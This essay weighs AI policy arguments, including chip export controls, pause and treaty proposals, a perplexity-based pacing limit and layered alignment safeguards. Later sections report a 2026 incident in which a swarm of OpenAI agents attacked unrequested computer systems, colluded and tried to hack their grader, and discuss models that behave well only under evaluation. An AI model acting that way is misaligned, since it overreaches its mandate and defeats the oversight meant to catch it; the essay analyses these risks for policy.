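US controls on AI chips can be evaded too. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI. The rules have changed several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them, but the government restricted that as well in April 2025, then relented in July. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for some stronger chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that sales of the most advanced chips remain banned.

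Smugglers buy chips through shell companies in other countries and ship them to China, sometimes labelled as tea or toys. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000, and attributed this partly to weak enforcement. Smugglers' profits from three reported cases were probably more than twice the annual budget of the US Bureau of Industry and Security for enforcing export controls.

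Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later, larger estimate. It puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press reports accounted for nearly 300,000. To allow for undetected smuggling, the researchers assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They made a second estimate from the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each one sells. The two estimates were fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators missed.

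The controls should be judged against what Chinese companies would have bought without them, which nobody knows. A critic who calls them a failure because a third of China's computing power is contraband leaves out this comparison. The smuggled chips amounted to about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the controls may work partly as a tax. However, CNAS cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

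Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rented them chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so Epoch AI's database lists about 50,000 as possibly missing.

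The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s or the equivalent. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't get round the rule by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

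How well chip export controls work will depend largely on what exporters know about the final customer. A Chinese company could try to rent chips through a shell company, the way smugglers buy them. CNAS has suggested software that lets owners prove where their chips are, which would help against smuggling but would not reveal who was using a chip over the internet.

### A delay of three to seven months

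The controls could be useful by delaying advanced AI in China, even if they can't keep it out forever. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

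A six-month delay can matter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users. Software companies with access to stronger closed models can use a delay to find and fix flaws before everyone can download a model like this. If they don't use the time, the delay is much less useful.

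The controls do not account for the whole lag. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi K3. The lag therefore also reflects how much companies invest in the models they give away and when they choose to release them. The Chinese releases that Raschka lists also don't show a growing gap. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Without the controls, the lag might have disappeared or stayed much the same.

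The lag also doesn't measure a country's capacity to run models for millions of users, which takes chips just as training does. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A Chinese lab could match the best American model and still be unable to offer it to as many people. But the imbalance in computing power has causes besides export controls, including the enormous sums that American companies spend on data centres.

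### The case for selling

Some critics of the controls say that cutting off American chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which then have the money and customers to improve. American companies also lose a lot of sales. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI. These critics compare the controls with an actual alternative, selling the chips, and argue that it would turn out better, so they aren't committing the nirvana fallacy.

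Supporters of the controls can answer that China wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does. After the United States lifted its restriction on the H20, China restricted imports of the chip. That fits the supporters' view, but it also fits the critics', because a government that has been cut off once has good reason not to depend on the same supplier again.

CNAS found that by 2025, only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China with known training hardware had been trained on Chinese chips. This suggests that the controls withheld chips that Chinese labs could not easily replace at the time. It is weaker evidence about 2030, the date the critics worry about.

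Chipmakers lose fewer sales to export controls when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to other buyers, a ban on selling to China costs it little. The January 2026 policy takes scarcity into account by requiring exporters to certify that there are enough chips for American buyers before they can sell to China.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in another CNAS piece for renting chips to China instead of selling them. American companies would still earn money from Chinese customers, and the government could cut off access later, which it can't do once a chip has been sold. The November rule requires a licence for large rentals, so BIS could still allow them. Its licensing decisions will determine whether the rule works as a ban or as a form of supervision.

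## Pauses and partial alignment methods

A pause would slow the leading AI companies, by agreement or by law, to give researchers more time to make AI safe. Critics who object only that any pause would be leaky and badly drafted commit the nirvana fallacy. Others argue that a partial pause would do more harm than no pause, or that it would achieve nothing unless nearly everyone complied. They may still be wrong, but they avoid the fallacy because they are comparing a pause with no pause.

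### Demands for a finished treaty

Governments rarely wait for a workable text before discussing a treaty, but some people demand one before they will discuss an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The nuclear powers agreed that they wanted to avoid a nuclear war and then spent decades working out the rules, with a partial test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and limits on American and Soviet missiles from 1972. All of these had gaps. North Korea tested a bomb 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nobody knows how much of that delay the treaty caused, but the test doesn't prove that the treaty had no effect.

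Negotiators need a shared goal. In 2021, members of the World Health Organization set out to write a pandemic treaty without agreeing on what it should achieve, and they ended up with few firm commitments. Avoiding nuclear war was an easier goal to share than stopping AI would be, because many people don't think AI is dangerous and the possible profits are enormous.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a 16-article draft international agreement that Scher wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agreement would ban large training runs and require countries to put their AI chips in facilities that international inspectors could monitor. The rules would cover anyone with more than about eight Nvidia H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000.

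Scher acknowledges that some parts of the plan might not work. Inspectors could easily find big data centres, because one H100 chip uses about as much power as a home and 50,000 of them use as much as a town. He thinks that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could count new processors as they leave the factory. Small data centres would be harder to find, and methods for checking what a chip is doing are at an early stage. The draft also bans AI research, since better algorithms would let people do more with fewer chips. Scher calls verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points.

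These gaps alone don't justify rejecting the treaty, but they would defeat its purpose if a few hundred hidden chips were enough to build superintelligence.

### How much time a pause buys

Many advocates of a pause want the United States to stop only if China does too. They want an agreement because of the dangers of stopping alone, so those dangers are not an argument against their proposal.

If the leading companies pause and a rival *m* months behind continues at the leaders' previous pace, the rival catches up after *m* months, so the pause gains at most about *m* months. The best Chinese open-weight model is roughly three months behind, so the limit would be about three months.

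This assumes that the rival doesn't depend on the leaders' work. If it learns from their models and published methods, it will slow down when they stop, and if it slows to half speed, the three months become six. If it hires their frustrated researchers, it may speed up. If the leaders use up their lead now, they also won't have it later, when the models may be more dangerous.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A company with a three-month lead can't gain that much time on its own. His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each AI company with employee-like access, which Anthropic has promised to allow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their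 governments would try to persuade authoritarian states to join. He doesn't want to halt training altogether.

### The case that a pause would backfire

In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander described a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help. Opponents argued that a pause would do more harm than good, because safety researchers would be stuck studying models no better than GPT-4, and AI development would move underground or to countries with looser rules. They also feared an "overhang", in which chips would keep improving during the pause and companies could use all the improvements at once when it ended, causing a jump in capabilities too sudden to manage.

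A longer pause creates a larger overhang. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years but only by about a third in one. Hardware progress alone is therefore a good reason not to lift a ten-year pause overnight, but a weak reason to oppose a one-year pause. Better algorithms would add to the overhang too, unless the pause covered research.

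The point about safety research was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, and compares studying alignment on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, partly because they misbehave in more serious ways. In one 2026 incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Researchers would have plenty to study during a pause at the current level.

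The worry about secret development has precedents. The Soviet Union ran a huge covert biological weapons programme for years after it joined the convention banning such weapons. But it could have built those weapons without a convention, so the relevant loss is what the honest countries gave up. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining. A country that stopped developing AI would give up far more. If only the careful countries stopped, the most reckless ones might develop advanced AI first. This is a serious objection to a treaty without good inspections.

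### If one defector is enough

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a pause needs almost perfect compliance. Countries often keep agreements because cheating would lose them future cooperation. The essay argues that this incentive disappears if whoever builds superintelligence first gains permanent control. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because forbidden research can look like ordinary software work until a late stage.

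The essay then applies minimax regret. Under this rule, a country picks the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, measured against the best choice it could have made. A country that pauses while a rival secretly wins could lose nearly everything. A country caught cheating faces sanctions or even military strikes. The essay treats these as a smaller loss, so it concludes that every country should cheat.

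Under this argument, perfection matters because a pause would only help if nobody cheated successfully. Its weakness is the assumption that a successful cheater would win. A reader replied under the essay that whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it, in which case the cheater would lose along with everyone else.

Suppose a mutual pause is worth 100 to a country, controlling superintelligence is worth 1,000, and losing control of it is worth −1,000. If the chance of losing control is 10%, the expected value of secretly racing and getting there first is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 800, so the country will be tempted to cheat. If the chance is 50%, the expected value is 0, which is less than the pause is worth. With these invented numbers, keeping the agreement is better once the chance exceeds 45%. However, a country convinced that its rival is already racing may race anyway,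 since it risks disaster either way and might at least win.

A stable pause would therefore need both sides to believe in the danger and to be able to check on each other. The essay grants that the prize may be a gamble, but argues that inspectors still couldn't tell safety research from cheating and that a new algorithm could get round a limit on chips. Scher concedes both weaknesses. The essay doesn't show that they are fatal, because it never estimates how far a small hidden project could get.

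### A speed limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed something milder than a pause. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a shared measure of AI models' capabilities. Companies would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

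The measure is perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To test it, researchers take new text and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower scores mean better predictions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast.

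Some of the measure's faults look fixable. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, and a common limit would stop the second model first. Measuring the loss per character would remove this problem.

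Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores, but raised three drawbacks, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Perplexity doesn't capture what models learn in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

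Companies could also change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that change but might miss a subtler one.

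Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of simulated tasks in which models practise, called reinforcement learning environments, and says it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's objections compare how companies would behave under the limit with how they behave now, and he says the limit could create a new harm. As an alternative, he suggests tracking loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He would have committed the nirvana fallacy if he had rejected the limit only because perplexity is an incomplete measure. But he doesn't estimate how much extra reinforcement learning a limit would cause or how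 much harm that would do, and companies could try to game his measures too.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates the benefit by comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the scores of the best open-weight models rose by 13.3. Improvements outside pretraining therefore produced gains at about 52% of the usual pace, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

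If the same is true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a strict limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A capability 12 months away would instead take about 23 months, or 16 to 34 across his range. The real delay would probably be shorter because companies would move money and researchers into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects. Still, the middle estimate is a delay of about 11 months, close to the extra year that Amodei wants.

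Larsen and colleagues think other ways of slowing AI would work better, but they still favour the limit. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which they think makes it incomplete but not harmful, unless it crowds out better rules. They also worry that a company that broke the agreement could quickly exploit an overhang of unused algorithms. They rightly argue that an overhang makes a limit worse than no limit only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first, although nobody has good numbers for that comparison.

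### The first critical try

Slowing down helps only if researchers use the time to find alignment methods that work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think partial methods won't be enough. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first sufficiently-critical try". Developers can correct a weak AI system that misbehaves and try again, but they may not get another chance with one powerful enough to overpower them. They can practise only on the weaker systems, and a method that works on those may fail on a stronger one. Soares compares the task to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch.

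AI developers hope to avoid such a test all at once. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, Altman said that the only way he knew to solve the problem was to learn early and limit the number of "one-shot-to-get-it-right scenarios". If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find most faults while the faults are still small. OpenAI's safety principles have also included defence in depth, which means stacking several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

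Yudkowsky and Soares aren't committing the nirvana fallacy, because they accept that partial methods improve today's chatbots and they propose an alternative, which is to stop building more powerful systems. Their argument depends on whether there will be one decisive step or many small ones. If capabilities grow gradually, developers get more practice, but at some point they still have to rely on their methods with a system they couldn't stop. If AI systems improve themselves quickly, that point may come before anyone has learned much from the previous model.

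### Layers that fail together

Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, all three miss a dangerous case 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, together they still miss 10%, so the second and third add no protection.

Even a small shared weakness can undo most of the benefit of combining safeguards. Suppose 2% of dangerous cases defeat all three safeguards, and each independently misses about 8% of the rest, for a total of about 10% each. Together they miss about 2.05%, some 20 times the 0.1% expected if all their failures were independent. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce that only to about 2%. The failure rate could be higher against a capable system that searched for cases all the safeguards miss.

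In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, to see how far their weaknesses overlap. Their analysis is conceptual, so it can't give the percentages needed for the arithmetic, but the overlap matters to anyone who relies on several layers.

Two common alignment methods have overlapping weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the other has a second AI system do the rating. Both reward answers that look good to the rater. A model that had learned to behave well only while being judged could do well under both, so combining them would offer little protection against that kind of deception.

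Safeguards can also start failing together because of what happens while they are running. According to Amodei, the swarm in the incident with OpenAI's agents acted as a devoted collective, in which agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the system that graded them.

Behaviour like this could undermine any plan in which AI agents check each other's work. To take invented figures, if three agents each cheated 2% of the time independently, all three would cheat on the same job 0.0008% of the time. If the first cheated 2% of the time and each of the others followed it 40% of the time, all three would cheat 0.32% of the time, 400 times as often. Real checkers may copy each other less, especially if they can't see one another's work, but a developer would have to test that before multiplying their individual cheating rates.

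### When safeguards encourage more risk

A partial method can also create false assurance. Suppose training cuts an AI agent's chance of causing a serious failure from 5% to 1%, and its owner responds by letting it control equipment worth six times as much. The expected loss rises by a fifth, from 5% to 6% of the original equipment's value.

Alignment tests can add to the problem. In a passage that Manheim quotes, Pachocki predicts that the main current methods of checking alignment will get less reliable as models improve, and that models will recognise tests more often. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, people could trust it more than they should.

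But leaving out the training would only restore the 5% risk. The owner would do better to keep the training and give the agent less to control until there is evidence from ordinary use, ideally gathered by people who don't profit from the results.
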